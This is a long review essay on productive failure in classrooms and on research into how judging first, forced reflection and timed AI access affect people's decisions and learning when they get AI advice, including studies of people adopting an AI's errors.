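In productive failure, students go without the answer for much longer than a few seconds. The two Singapore classes that Kapur and Bielaczyc compared reported being equally engaged, but engaged students can still be frustrated. The closest evidence on how such lessons feel comes from physics classes at Harvard, where students worked on problems for short periods before the teacher explained them.

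Deslauriers and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning*, randomly divided the students in an introductory course between two rooms. Both groups had the same handout of about six problems. According to the researchers' article in TheScienceBreaker, *Are students learning as much as they think they are?*, students in one room worked on each problem in small groups for about five minutes, and the teacher then spent about five minutes on the solution, concentrating on what they had found difficult. In the other room, an experienced lecturer explained the same solutions for the full ten minutes per problem. The groups swapped methods for the next class, on a different topic.

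At the end of each class, students rated statements such as "I feel like I learned a great deal from this lecture", then took a multiple-choice test. They scored higher when they had tried the problems themselves, but felt they had learned less.

Deslauriers and colleagues think that students took the extra effort as a sign of poor learning. A smooth explanation is easy to follow, and a listener can mistake this ease for understanding. Such mistakes matter for students who work alone. Kirk-Johnson and colleagues (2019) point out in *Perceiving effort as poor learning* that students have to choose between rereading a chapter and quizzing themselves on it, often without knowing the research on learning.

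The Hechinger Report's *College students often don't know when they're learning* reported that Harvard students interviewed about the active classes found them "disjointed" and disliked switching so often between group work and the teacher's feedback. They also worried that nobody would correct their errors, even though the teacher explained every solution. Deslauriers told the Harvard Gazette, in *Lessons in learning*, that active learning can feel frustrating at first. The survey asked students about learning and teaching methods but not about their emotions during the problems, so it can't show whether frustration helped them, harmed them or made no difference.

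The timing may have made the active classes feel worse. Students had spent the first 11 weeks of the course in conventional classes, and each group had only one active class in the experiment. Deslauriers reports that overall course evaluations rose in the Harvard courses that switched to active learning, which suggests the initial reaction may not last.

In *Active Versus Passive Learning in Large-Group Sessions in Medical School*, Boedeker, Schlingmann and colleagues (2024) found no such conflict between feeling and learning. They used a similar design and an adapted version of the same survey with 146 second-year students at Baylor College of Medicine. In the active session, teams discussed a question about a patient for one or two minutes and chose an answer before the instructor explained it. After the active session, students scored 0.27 standard deviations higher on the test than after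 a lecture, and rated their feeling of learning 0.56 standard deviations higher.

These students had already done team-based learning in their first year, and their tasks were shorter than the ones at Harvard. Either difference could explain why they liked the active sessions. People can also overestimate what an active lesson teaches them, as well as underestimate it. In this study, students with weaker first-year marks gained nearly half a standard deviation on the test. Those with stronger marks gained only 0.05, which could easily be chance, but their feeling of learning still rose by 0.48 standard deviations.

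How the instructor runs the class also seems to matter. In *Instructor facilitation mediates students' negative perceptions of active learning instruction*, 67.5% of students in classes with a lot of group activity felt they had learned a great deal, compared with 77% in classes with little. The title attributes negative views partly to instructors' facilitation, so students may have been rating how well the instructor ran the group work as much as the effort it required.

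### Making people think about AI advice

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) studied this question for AI advice in *To Trust or to Think*. They borrowed the idea of cognitive forcing from medicine, a design feature that makes people think at the moment of decision, such as a delay, a checklist or a required first answer. They expected forcing to reduce overreliance but also to make the AI less pleasant to use.

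The 199 participants, recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk, saw photographs of meals. For each meal, they had to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and replace it with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. They chose each ingredient from a list of about ten, so a random guess would find the ingredient to replace about 10% of the time and get both right about 1% of the time.

A simulated AI listed the ingredients it recognized, suggested four replacements for the one with the most carbohydrate, and showed how each would affect carbohydrate and flavour. It identified the main source of carbohydrate in 75% of the meals. In the rest, it missed that ingredient and suggested replacing the next highest, which was already low in carbohydrate. People could notice the missing ingredient by comparing the AI's list with the photograph.

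Two ordinary designs showed the suggestion and explanation immediately, and one of them added a warning when the AI was uncertain. The three forcing designs were:

- judge-first;
- on demand, in which people saw the suggestion only if they clicked a button;
- waiting, in which the suggestion appeared after 30 seconds.

Each participant answered two blocks of questions, with a different design for each block. After a practice question, each block had nine questions with right suggestions and three with wrong ones. Some blocks had no AI at all. The table shows the averages:

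| | No AI | Ordinary designs | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All questions** | | | |
| Found the main carbohydrate | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Also chose the best replacement | 17% | 35% | 33% |
| **When the AI was wrong** | | | |
| Found the main carbohydrate | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Chose the AI's wrong ingredient | Does not apply | 64% | 48% |
| Also chose the best replacement | 18% | 3% | 9% |

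Forcing helped people when the AI was wrong. They were less likely to choose the wrong ingredient it suggested and more than three times as likely to find the right one. But they still did much worse than people without AI. Wrong advice lowered performance by 41 percentage points in the ordinary designs, and forcing restored only 19 of those points.

Forcing made no significant difference to overall accuracy, and both kinds of design left people well below the AI's own 75%. The averages imply that when the AI was right, people found the main carbohydrate about 72% of the time with the ordinary designs and 67% with forcing. Over 100 questions, forcing would therefore add about five correct choices when the advice was bad and lose about four when it was good. These are rough estimates from rounded figures, but they show the same trade of one kind of error for another as the invented example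 with the more accurate AI.

The experiment doesn't show how much judging first contributed. Buçinca and colleagues found no significant differences between the three forcing designs, but each design had only about 130 decisions with wrong advice, too few to detect a modest difference. In the on-demand design, some people may also have avoided the AI's mistakes without thinking any harder, because they never clicked the button and so never saw its wrong suggestions.

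### Did people dislike being made to think?

Buçinca and colleagues conclude that there is a trade-off, in which people do best against wrong advice with the designs they like and trust least. Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* puts it more simply, reporting that participants "disliked" the interventions. The average ratings don't support that. After each block, people rated their agreement with four statements from 1 to 5:

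| | No AI | Ordinary designs | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would like to use the system often | 3.13 | 3.78 | 3.62 |
| Trusted the AI's suggestions | Does not apply | 3.91 | 3.72 |
| Found the task difficult | 3.66 | 2.86 | 2.84 |
| Found the system complex | 3.19 | 2.64 | 2.95 |

The ordinary and forcing designs showed a statistically significant difference only in complexity. People trusted the forcing designs slightly less and were slightly less keen to use them, but chance could explain both differences, and both ratings were still on the positive side of the scale. They also found the task no more difficult with forcing.

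The evidence for a trade-off is mainly correlations between people's ratings and their performance. People who trusted the AI more, or were more eager to use it, did worse when it was wrong. People who rated the task as harder were better at identifying the main carbohydrate when the AI was wrong, but did worse when it was right.

These correlations don't show that the forcing designs made people unhappy. Someone who trusts an AI will follow more of its suggestions, including the wrong ones, whatever the design. Catching the AI's mistakes could also have lowered people's ratings, because they gave them at the end of each block. A person who noticed that the AI had overlooked a bowl of rice would have answered that question correctly and had a good reason to trust the AI less. The AI was wrong a quarter of the time, so lower trust in it may reflect better judgment.

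### People who enjoy mental effort

If people dislike forcing because it is hard work, those who enjoy thinking should mind it least. Buçinca and colleagues measured this enjoyment, which psychologists call need for cognition, with four questions, and divided the participants at the median. The results went in the opposite direction:

| | Higher need for cognition: ordinary | Higher: forcing | Lower need for cognition: ordinary | Lower: forcing |
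|---|---|---|---|---|
| **When the AI was wrong** | | | | |
| Found the main carbohydrate | 8% | 29% | 9% | 26% |
| Chose the AI's wrong ingredient | 77% | 57% | 50% | 37% |
| **Ratings from 1 to 5** | | | | |
| Trusted the AI's suggestions | 3.89 | 3.56 | 3.93 | 3.93 |
| Would like to use the system often | 3.75 | 3.44 | 3.73 | 3.86 |

The clearest sign of dislike in the experiment came from the half of participants with a higher need for cognition, who should have enjoyed the effort most. They trusted the forcing designs significantly less than the ordinary ones and were significantly less keen to use them. The other half showed no significant difference on either rating.

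They may have trusted the AI less because they had caught more of its mistakes, but people in the other half also found the main carbohydrate much more often with forcing, and their trust did not fall. Or people who like to think may resent a computer deciding when they should do it. Buçinca and colleagues did not test either explanation. The two results are also not very secure (*p* = .02 and *p* = .03), given how many comparisons the researchers made.

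Enjoying mental effort, which psychologists call need for cognition, did not protect people from bad advice in the ordinary designs. People with a higher need for cognition chose the AI's wrong ingredient 77% of the time, compared with 50% for the others. The others were no better at finding the right ingredient and instead chose a different wrong one more often.

Buçinca and colleagues also conclude that forcing mainly benefits people with a higher need for cognition, and could widen the gap between them and people with a lower need. The evidence for this depends on the measure. When the advice was wrong, forcing raised accuracy on the whole answer from 2% to 11% in the higher group and from 3% to 6% in the lower group, where the gain was not significant. On finding the main carbohydrate, both groups improved significantly and by similar amounts, 21 and 17 percentage points. The researchers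 tested each group separately, and a significant result in one group but not the other is weak evidence that the groups differ.

### What does a low rating mean?

Professionals may react differently from people doing small online jobs. In Everett and colleagues' trial, nearly all the physicians liked working with the AI, whether they judged first or saw its advice from the start. Each physician tried only one order, so the trial doesn't show which they would choose. The psychologist Giuseppe Riva told Communications of the ACM that professionals may be more willing to accept designs that slow them down when the stakes are high, while consumers usually abandon such designs. The trial fits what he said about professionals, but it lasted about an hour, and physicians might feel differently after a year of having to answer first for every patient.

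People are most likely to dislike useful effort when it improves a later result that they can't yet see. Pan and Rivers's participants had no running score for each method, and the Harvard students rated their lesson before they took the test. In such cases, a teacher can show people their results. If they do better with the harder method and their opinion of it improves, their early dislike was a poor guide to its value.

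A low rating is more likely to mean that effort was wasted when the extra work doesn't affect what people do next. The Mars radiologists who judged first seldom called the AI useful and almost never changed an answer after seeing its estimates, so their low opinion of it seems accurate. Similarly, a 30-second wait may help someone who studies the photograph, but it wastes the time of anyone who looks at another browser tab instead.

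The reasons people give for a rating can be more informative than the rating itself. A student who says a problem was hard could be describing either kind of effort. But if students say they never found out whether their answers were right, the teacher should check whether the lesson left out the correction.

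## Does trying first protect learning when AI helps?

People who try a maths problem before reading an AI's explanation seem to learn more than people who read the explanation first. But judging first doesn't reliably help people learn when the AI recommends an answer. No experiment seems to have varied only the order and then tested people days later. The classroom research should apply more directly to learning than to decision accuracy, because it measures what people can later do without help.

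### Learning from advice about meals

People sometimes learn from advice while using it to make a decision, which psychologists call incidental learning. *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?* (Gajos and Mamykina, 2022) tested whether this happens with AI advice. Participants saw two meals and chose the one with more of a given nutrient (carbohydrate, fat, protein or fibre). Each question depended on one fact, such as that avocados contain a lot of fat, and each fact came up in three questions with different meals. The first question measured what the person already knew, the second came with some kind of help or feedback, and the third tested what they had learned.

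Three experiments, each with more than 200 people, tested different kinds of AI help. In the first, people saw a recommendation and an explanation before answering. In the second, they answered first, then saw the recommendation and explanation and could change their answer. In the third, they saw only the explanation ("Avocados are a significant source of fat") and had to work out the answer themselves.

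Every participant also answered some questions without AI. After some of these they saw only whether they were right, and after others they also read an explanation. The scores below show how much of the possible improvement people made, on average, after the first question. For example, someone who went from 50% right to 75% would score 0.5.

| Kind of AI help | While the AI helped | Later, after AI help | Later, after "right" or "wrong" only | Later, after "right" or "wrong" and an explanation |
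|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation and explanation at once | 0.34 | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.33 |
| Judge-first, then recommendation and explanation | 0.39 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.35 |
| Explanation only | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.32 |

All three kinds of AI help improved people's answers at the time. But only the explanation by itself taught them more than being told whether they were right. Gajos and Mamykina repeated this result with new participants.

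The second row suggests that making a first judgment is not enough to protect learning. People learned a good deal when they answered, found out whether they were right and read an explanation, but they learned nothing measurable when they answered and then read the same kind of explanation alongside an AI recommendation. They tried first in both cases, so the difference must come from what happened after they answered.

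One difference is that people could tell from the feedback whether they had made a mistake, but from the AI's recommendation only whether it disagreed with them. The AI was always right, but people had been told it was right "most of the time but not always". Gajos and Mamykina also suggest that people may study feedback more carefully than optional advice, or may accept or reject a recommendation without thinking about the reasons for it. They add that judging first may reduce overreliance because people think harder about what they already know, not because they combine that knowledge with the AI's information. If so, judging first could keep people from relying too much on the AI without helping them learn.

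These experiments measured learning within minutes, since the whole study typically took about six minutes. Each experiment tested a different kind of AI help, so none compared the three directly. The displays also differed, with green arrows drawing attention to the explanation in the third experiment and to the recommended answer in the other two.

*Verification Learning Theory* (Trattner, 2026), a theory of how people learn from checking AI advice, offers one way to understand the results. Its example is a claim that a sports drink helps people who rarely exercise, when the only trial studied trained athletes. If an AI says the evidence is insufficient, a user can copy that verdict without looking at the trial. But if the user is asked which change to the trial would make it relevant, they have to compare its participants with the people in the claim.

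According to the theory, people learn mainly from checks like this, whether they check because the task requires it or because they distrust the AI. They must then get a correct explanation from a source other than the AI. Gajos and Mamykina's explanation-only design also gave people no answer to copy, but it didn't provide the independent feedback the theory requires. Trattner has simulated the theory but not yet tested it on people.

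### Asking for answers or hints

If an AI supplies the answers during practice, people may do worse later without it. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) tested this in three randomized experiments with 1,222 people in the US. Two used fraction problems, such as (7/8 − 1/2) × 5/6, and the third used reading questions from practice material for the SAT, a US college admissions test.

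Some participants practised with GPT-5 in a sidebar, while others practised without it. The AI already had the solution to each problem, so participants could get it by typing "answer?". Then the sidebar disappeared without warning, and everyone had three more problems to solve alone. Participants could skip a problem without penalty, and Liu and colleagues treated skipping as a sign of giving up.

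| | People analysed | Solved after practice with AI | Solved after practice without AI | Skipped after practice with AI | Skipped after practice without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second experiment | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the harm. Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved fewer than three of the practice problems, but people who were bad at fractions could reach three by asking the AI. The exclusions removed 43 of the 163 people who practised without AI and only 6 of the 191 who practised with it, which left the group without AI stronger on average. The second experiment instead screened people with a short test before practice. The effect on solving problems fell from *d* = 0.45 to *d* = 0.20, and the difference in skipping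 was no longer significant. For reading, the effect on solving problems was *d* = 0.42.

In the fraction experiments, people without AI saw the correct solution whenever they got a practice problem wrong. This gave them the sequence that learning research recommends, an attempt followed by a correction. People with AI could follow the same sequence, but they could also get the answer without trying.

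In the second experiment, 61% of the AI group said they had used the AI mainly to get answers, and they later solved 65% of the problems. The 27% who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, and the 12% who said they had not used the AI solved 89%. People who never had access to AI solved 77%.

Liu and colleagues did not randomly assign people to ask for answers or hints, so this contrast may reflect existing differences between the people who chose each. The third group's results suggest that it does, at least in part. These 37 people had access to AI but chose to practise without it, and they scored 12 points higher than people who had no access. They were probably more skilled or motivated to begin with, and the same could be true of people who asked for hints. The groups did not differ significantly on the earlier test, but that test had only three easy problems.

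Even taken at face value, the figures suggest that hints avoided the harm without adding any benefit, since people who asked for them did about as well as people without AI. Bastani and colleagues (2025) did randomize the kind of help, and they found a similar pattern. They gave some high-school students unrestricted access to GPT-4 during maths practice. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) reports that those students did 48% better than others during practice and 17% worse on a later exam without AI. Trattner notes that a version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided this drop in exam scores.

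None of these designs required people to try before the AI would help. Liu and colleagues offer two explanations for why people gave up, which suggest that trying first might be useful. People used to instant answers may feel that unaided work is slower and harder than before. They may also never find out what they can do by themselves. A required attempt would give them a chance to find out, but the experiments tested neither explanation.

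### Deciding when to unlock the AI

A teacher could also keep the AI locked until a student has struggled for a while. *Access Timing as Scaffolding* let an algorithm decide when to unlock it and tested this with 105 university students. They read three short texts about social media and self-image, with three multiple-choice questions on each. At every step, the algorithm either unlocked an AI chatbot for the current text or kept it locked, based on how often the student had failed the current question, how long they had spent on the text and whether they had used AI for earlier texts.

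The researchers trained the algorithm on simulated students, using a numerical reward based partly on productive failure. The reward was higher when the algorithm gave students access to AI after they had struggled, and lower when it gave access early. The reward was also higher if students alternated between texts with AI and texts without it, and if they finished quickly.

After a drawing game to take their minds off the texts, the students answered similar questions without AI:

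| AI access during practice | Average score out of 8 | Average requests to the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Always | 4.0 | 11.3 |
| When the algorithm allowed it | 5.1 | 2.5 |
| Never | 5.3 | 0 |

Students with timed access did significantly better than students with constant access (*d* = 0.59) and were better at judging which of their answers were right. But they did no better than students who had no AI, and 43% of them never used the AI. The benefit may therefore come from using less AI, whatever the timing. To separate the effects of amount and timing, the study would need another group with the same amount of access at different times.

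Constant access may also look worse in this experiment than it would in ordinary use, because the experimenter strongly encouraged students to use the AI whenever they could. All the students in a session had the same kind of access, and there were only nine sessions, so a few unusually good or bad ones could have affected the result, and the analysis did not account for this.

A second experiment compared equal periods of AI access early and late in a task. Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026), in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, asked 393 people to imagine they were on a city council. A company had contaminated the water and was offering to deal with the contamination if the city dropped its lawsuits. Participants read seven documents, some unreliable or irrelevant, and wrote an essay defending a decision. They had 10 or 30 minutes, and could use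 an AI chatbot in the first third of that time, the last third, throughout or never.

With 10 minutes, people who had AI from the start wrote better essays than those without AI, scoring 3.8 on average compared with 2.8. The scale mainly counted valid arguments and references to the documents. People who began alone tended to do better when they had 30 minutes. So working alone first is useful only if people have enough time, and workplaces that adopt AI to save time may not give them enough.

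The essay doesn't measure learning, because some people could use AI while finishing it. Zhi and colleagues also asked people to summarize the documents from memory. In the 30-minute version, those who had AI from the start remembered less than those who never had it. This fits the idea that early help stops people from taking in the material, but the test came straight after the essay, so it doesn't show what they would have remembered a week later.

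### When AI access increased learning

AI access doesn't always reduce learning. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic (blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing) and write an essay of about 500 words. They randomly chose which students could use AI. All the students then took a short test without AI. About a week later, they took another test and wrote a new essay on the same topic, again without AI.

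The students who had been allowed to use AI scored 7.2 percentage points (0.28 standard deviations) higher on the first test than the others, who averaged 56%. A week later, they were still 3.9 points (0.21 standard deviations) ahead of the others, who averaged 50%. The essays they later wrote alone were also better, by 0.24 standard deviations.

According to the students' records, about 70% of those with permission to use AI did so. Of the students with permission, 56% asked it to explain a concept, 29% to draft text, 23% to edit and 16% to summarize a reading. Both groups spent the same total time on the task, but students with AI permission spent a little less of it writing and more of it reading and searching. They also enjoyed the task more.

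Contractor and Reyes grouped the AI users by what they asked it to do. About 61% used the AI mainly as a tutor, 9% had it do the work, and 27% did both. The tutoring and mixed groups scored higher than students without AI on both tests. Students who had the AI do the work submitted better essays in the first session, but the advantage was gone a week later. This comparison has the same weakness as the one between answers and hints, because students chose how to use the AI. The group that had the AI do the work was also small, probably about seven people.

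The tasks may explain much of the difference from Liu and colleagues' results. Most adults have already learned fractions, so they mainly need practice, which they lose when an AI supplies the answers. A student who knows nothing about carbon capture needs an explanation, which an AI can give. The incentives also differed. The undergraduates knew they would be tested and earned more for doing well, while Liu and colleagues paid people the same however many problems they solved.

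Students in this experiment learned more even though they did not have to try anything before using the AI. That is good evidence against a general rule that students must make an attempt before using AI. It doesn't show whether they would have learned even more by first trying to explain the topic themselves.

AI help can also affect what people remember about their own work. *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) compared students who wrote programs with ChatGPT and students who wrote them without AI. On a quiz about the work they had just submitted, the ChatGPT group scored 41% and the other group 53%, and the gap was the same 48 hours later. Right after the session, 48% of the ChatGPT group and 85% of the others could accurately recall a line of their own code. This looks like the generation effect, since people remembered more of what they had written themselves.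 But someone who forgets the details of one program may still be able to write another.

### Taking part in the work

People may keep more of what they learn if they go on thinking while the AI helps, whether they or the AI tries first. Li, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance*, using two board games, Connect Four (139 people) and Othello (111 people). Each person played out the end of a game with an AI coach available, then did one or two similar puzzles alone. The coach had access to the best next move and would reveal it if asked.

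People who explained their thinking to the coach tended to do better later (a correlation of 0.36, where 1 is a perfect correlation), while people who asked for the solution tended to do worse (−0.22). They also tended to do better when the coach had explained the position (0.23) and worse when it had given the next move (−0.24).

Li and colleagues say that these are associations, not effects. Players who understand the position have more thoughts to explain, and those who are lost have more reason to ask for the move. The researchers excluded self-described skilled players, but this removes only the most obvious differences in ability. The study also can't show whether trying first helped, because everyone made their first move before the coach became available.

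In *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* (2026), a study of a university course on mathematical proofs, students with earlier access to AI support got higher homework scores than the other students, but the groups did not differ significantly on a midterm without AI. One student said the AI made them more confident that a finished solution was correct, but not entirely more confident about new problems. Homework marks would have misled the instructor about what students had learned, as they did in the physics course with mixed topics.

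### Testing only the order

Osano (2026), in *Ascertaining Learning*, argues that mathematics students should "construct before you delegate", because they can't check an AI's proof if they have never learned to build one. Osano also asks whether this is a real limit on how people learn or just a product of how universities have taught mathematics. An experiment could help settle this by randomly assigning people to try a problem either before or after seeing the AI's help, keeping everything else the same, and testing them without AI days or weeks later.

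There seem to be no published experiments that do all of this. Two come close, and they point in different directions.

In the first study, *Math Education with Large Language Models*, Kumar, Rothschild and colleagues (2023) gave 1,200 people high-school maths problems to practise. Some tried each problem before seeing the correct answer and others after, and some also got an AI explanation. Everyone then answered new but similar questions without help, though there was no delayed test. The explanations helped more than the answers alone, and they helped most when people had tried the problem first. People who read the explanation before trying still gained something.

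In a second experiment, Kumar and colleagues used AI explanations with arithmetic errors and wrong final answers. People learned less from these than from correct explanations, but more than from seeing only the correct answer. A flawed explanation may still show a useful method, but it would be little help to someone who has to act on the final answer.

The other experiment included a delayed test but changed more than the order. In *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (Trattner, 2026), 552 US adults practised judging ten health claims. One group saw the AI's verdict and explanation first. Another saw the evidence and had to make a judgment before the AI gave the same verdict and explanation, and a third practised with sources but no AI. The AI was always right. After a median of eight days, 474 participants returned to judge sixteen new claims, with evidence but no AI.

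Judging first had no detectable benefit. The odds of a correct answer were about 21% lower for people who had judged first than for people who had seen the verdict first (odds ratio 0.79, 95% interval 0.62 to 1.00). For example, if the second group got 70% right, the first would get about 65%. The difference just missed statistical significance, and the groups also differed in the feedback they saw and the chance to revise their answers. The result is therefore weak evidence that judging first does harm, and it does not support the idea that judging first protects later judgment.

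The two results may differ because of what people could learn from the explanations. In the maths experiment, people could use the method they had just read about on the next question. People may learn less about one health claim from an explanation of another, unless the explanation also makes clear which general rule to apply. The delay could also matter, since nobody knows whether the advantage in the maths experiment would have lasted eight days.

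Later practice may also matter more than the first attempt. Akgun and Toker (2026), in *Do Gains from Generative AI–Enabled Adaptive Pretesting Persist?*, followed undergraduates for seven weeks after a lesson. All of them had tried AI-assisted practice questions before the lesson, so the study can't show what trying first contributed. Akgun and Toker then randomly assigned the students to different kinds of further practice, and concluded that lasting learning depended on how that practice was organized.

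There is even less evidence about professionals. Trattner cites a colonoscopy study that compared doctors' unaided performance before and after their clinics introduced AI, but the study did not test whether a first look without AI helps doctors keep their skill.

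## Where does the comparison between a lesson and AI advice fail?

A lesson ends with the correct answer, but AI advice may be wrong, so a radiologist who drops a diagnosis to follow that advice may be dropping the right one. Several other differences make it harder for the radiologist to find out which diagnosis was right. The comparison works better when people see many similar cases and reliably learn how each one turned out.

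### One X-ray, four combinations

Suppose a radiologist examines an X-ray of a broken wrist, records a judgment and then sees the AI's answer. Each of them can be right or wrong, which gives four combinations. Rosenbacke (2025), in a doctoral thesis on how clinicians work with AI, names the errors that three of them can lead to:

| First judgment | AI's answer | What can go wrong | Does the learning research predict a benefit? |
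|---|---|---|---|
| Fracture | Fracture | Nothing, if the radiologist keeps the answer | Yes, better memory for the answer |
| No fracture | Fracture | The radiologist ignores the AI ("true conflict" error) | Yes, because the right answer follows a failed attempt |
| Fracture | No fracture | The radiologist gives in to the AI ("false conflict" error) | No |
| No fracture | No fracture | The AI confirms the mistake ("false confirmation" error) | No |

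Productive failure and errorful generation resemble only the case where the radiologist misses the fracture and the AI reports it. Even then, the research predicts that the radiologist will remember or understand the answer better, which may help with the next wrist, but not that they will accept the AI's advice about this one. When the AI is wrong, the radiologist's first attempt could help them remember the AI's wrong answer.

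Students know that the teacher's answer is right, but the radiologist sees only whether the AI agrees, and can't tell from that which disagreements should change their mind. In the earlier invented example, where a person was right 70% of the time and an AI 85%, they disagreed in 36 cases out of a hundred. A person who switched to the AI's answer every time they disagreed, as a student reasonably would with a teacher, would replace a right answer with a wrong one in 10 or 11 of those cases.

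### Learning the AI's mistakes

People who follow wrong advice from an AI sometimes keep making the same mistake after the AI is gone. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, studied this in three experiments with an invented disease. Participants classified images of tissue samples as positive or negative according to whether dark or light cells were in the majority. They all practised this rule with feedback first.

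Participants then classified 60 samples with a simulated AI's answer on the screen. The AI was right about 50 of them and wrong about the other ten, which all had the same mix of colours (60% dark and 40% light in two of the experiments). After that, participants classified 25 more samples without the AI.

The third experiment, with 243 people, included a group that never had the AI. This group and one of the two groups with AI also read a warning that AI systems are "not infallible" and can be biased. These are the error rates on the kind of sample that the AI got wrong:

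| | While the AI was on | After it was off |
|---|---|---|
| Never had the AI | 4% | 6% |
| Had the AI, with a warning | 32% | 15% |
| Had the AI, without a warning | 35% | 24% |

People without AI rarely made these mistakes, so the advice must have caused most of them. Errors fell once the AI was turned off, but the group without a warning still made them four times as often as people who had never had the AI.

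More than 80% of participants who had the AI said they had noticed errors, and on average they thought it was wrong about 20% of the time, close to the true figure of 17%. Many still followed its advice when it was wrong.

Medical students did no better when Vicente, Matute and colleagues (2025) gave 86 of them the same kind of task in *Machine learning systems as mentors in human learning*. On the samples that the AI got wrong, students who used it made errors 35% of the time while they had it and 26% of the time after it was removed. Students who never had it made errors 1% of the time throughout. Students who had used the AI also classified 76% of new samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells, which had no right answer, in the direction of its mistake, compared with 39% for the others. On all other samples, they later made slightly fewer errors than students who had never had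 the AI, so they may also have learned something useful from it.

The evidence on warnings is mixed. In Vicente and Matute's first experiment, with 175 university students, those who read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong made errors on 13% of the critical samples while the AI was on. Students who read that 80% were right made errors on 20% of them, and those who read neither statement made errors on 29%. In the second, with 198 people, a general warning cut these errors from about 30% to 17%. In the third, the warning made hardly any difference while the AI was on.

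Vicente and Matute conclude that the warning in the third experiment still reduced later errors, because the people who read it no longer differed significantly from those who had never had the AI. But the warned group didn't differ significantly from the people who had the AI without a warning either, so this is weak evidence. By contrast, Requarth (2026) says in *Why expertise won't protect you from AI's influence* that warning people about a biased AI doesn't help them avoid its effects.

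The AI's answer appeared with the sample in all these experiments, so they can't show whether judging first would have protected people. Judging first might have made it more obvious that the AI was breaking a rule they knew. But the participants had already learned that rule from correct feedback, and ten wrong answers were enough to disturb it. Experiments on productive failure include nothing similar, because the teaching in them is correct.

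### An answer without a reason

In the Singapore lessons, the teacher explained where each student's formula worked and where it failed. The simulated AI in Vicente and Matute's experiments displayed only "positive" or "negative", and the AI at Mars gave a percentage for each finding. A radiologist who has missed a fracture can learn from such an answer that it differs from their own, but not what they overlooked or why.

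A language model can give reasons for a wrong answer as well as a right one. *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomized trial of correct and misleading explanations with 111 medical students early in their training. According to a news report on the trial (Solan, 2026), students diagnosed 21% of cases correctly without an explanation, 23% with a correct one and 9% with a misleading one. Both kinds of explanation made students more confident.

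*The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia University's biomedical informatics department, describes a similar pattern in laypeople. A language model's explanations improved their diagnoses by about 13% when the model was right and worsened them by about 21% when it was wrong.

Whether explanations help on average therefore depends on how often the AI is right. If Columbia's figures are percentage points, the gains outweigh the losses when the AI is right more than about 62% of the time. In Teng and colleagues' figures, a correct explanation added 2 points and a misleading one took away 12, so the AI would have to be right more than about 86% of the time. The true threshold may be even higher, because the 2-point gain was not statistically significant. A teacher's explanations are reliable enough that students don't need to make this calculation.

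### When the truth comes late or never

When a radiologist and an AI both miss a fracture, nothing prompts a second look or a correction. *AI and XAI second opinion*, an article on AI in medical diagnosis, describes such false confirmations as exceedingly difficult to detect. It also discusses a dispute over what doctors should do when an AI agrees with them. The philosophers Kempt and Nagel would accept the AI's judgment as a second opinion unless it differs significantly from the doctor's. In *Agree to disagree*, Jongsma and Sand (2022) reject the idea that agreement settles the matter and want a second human opinion whether or not the AI agrees.

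Agreement between the AI and the doctor is evidence that their answer is right if they make different mistakes, but the more their mistakes overlap, the weaker that evidence is. Jongsma and Sand's proposal would catch some shared errors, but it would take a lot of extra work. In the invented example, the person and the AI agree in 64 out of 100 cases and are both wrong in only four or five of those, so a second doctor would have to check all 64 to have a chance of finding the errors.

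The patient's later history may reveal the mistake, perhaps weeks afterwards and to a different doctor. In other work, nobody ever discovers it. A bank that refuses a loan, for example, doesn't find out whether the applicant would have repaid it. Learning research gives little reason to expect much learning in these cases, since both the benefit of guessing and hypercorrection depend on eventually seeing the right answer.

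Most research on AI advice also leaves out this step. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) examined 74 studies of people working with AI. Only 10 of them told participants in any condition the right answer afterwards. The typical study was a single session of about 30 cases with no practice. Participants therefore have little chance to learn when to trust the AI, and the results may underestimate what people could do with experience.

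### Deciding whether to change an answer

In a productive failure lesson, students are meant to replace their first answer with the one the teacher presents. A student who still prefers the range to the standard deviation at the end hasn't learned what the lesson was meant to teach. But if every radiologist adopted every answer the AI gave, the hospital would be paying for radiologists without getting more accuracy than the AI provides alone. Radiologists add value by changing their answer in some cases and keeping it in others, which productive failure doesn't train anyone to do.

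A professional can also decline to decide, for instance by ordering another scan. AI advice seems to make people less willing to do this. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports an experiment in which people withheld judgment about 35% of the time without AI and 1% of the time with it. When they had money at stake, the figure with AI rose only to 7%.

Rejecting advice can also take more work than accepting it. Accepting the answer is easier in a lesson too, but there it is the right choice. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 people check figures for greenhouse gas emissions that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. Those who had to enter the right figure whenever they marked one as wrong made less effort to check and accepted more of the AI's mistakes.

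### The cost of being wrong

In the Singapore classroom, a student's wrong formula did no harm, because no football club used it to hire a striker. At work, people can do harm by keeping a wrong first judgment after seeing the advice or by abandoning a right one. Some of these errors are also worse than others. Missing a disease is usually worse than sending a healthy patient for another test, while a teacher can treat most wrong formulas as equally useful.

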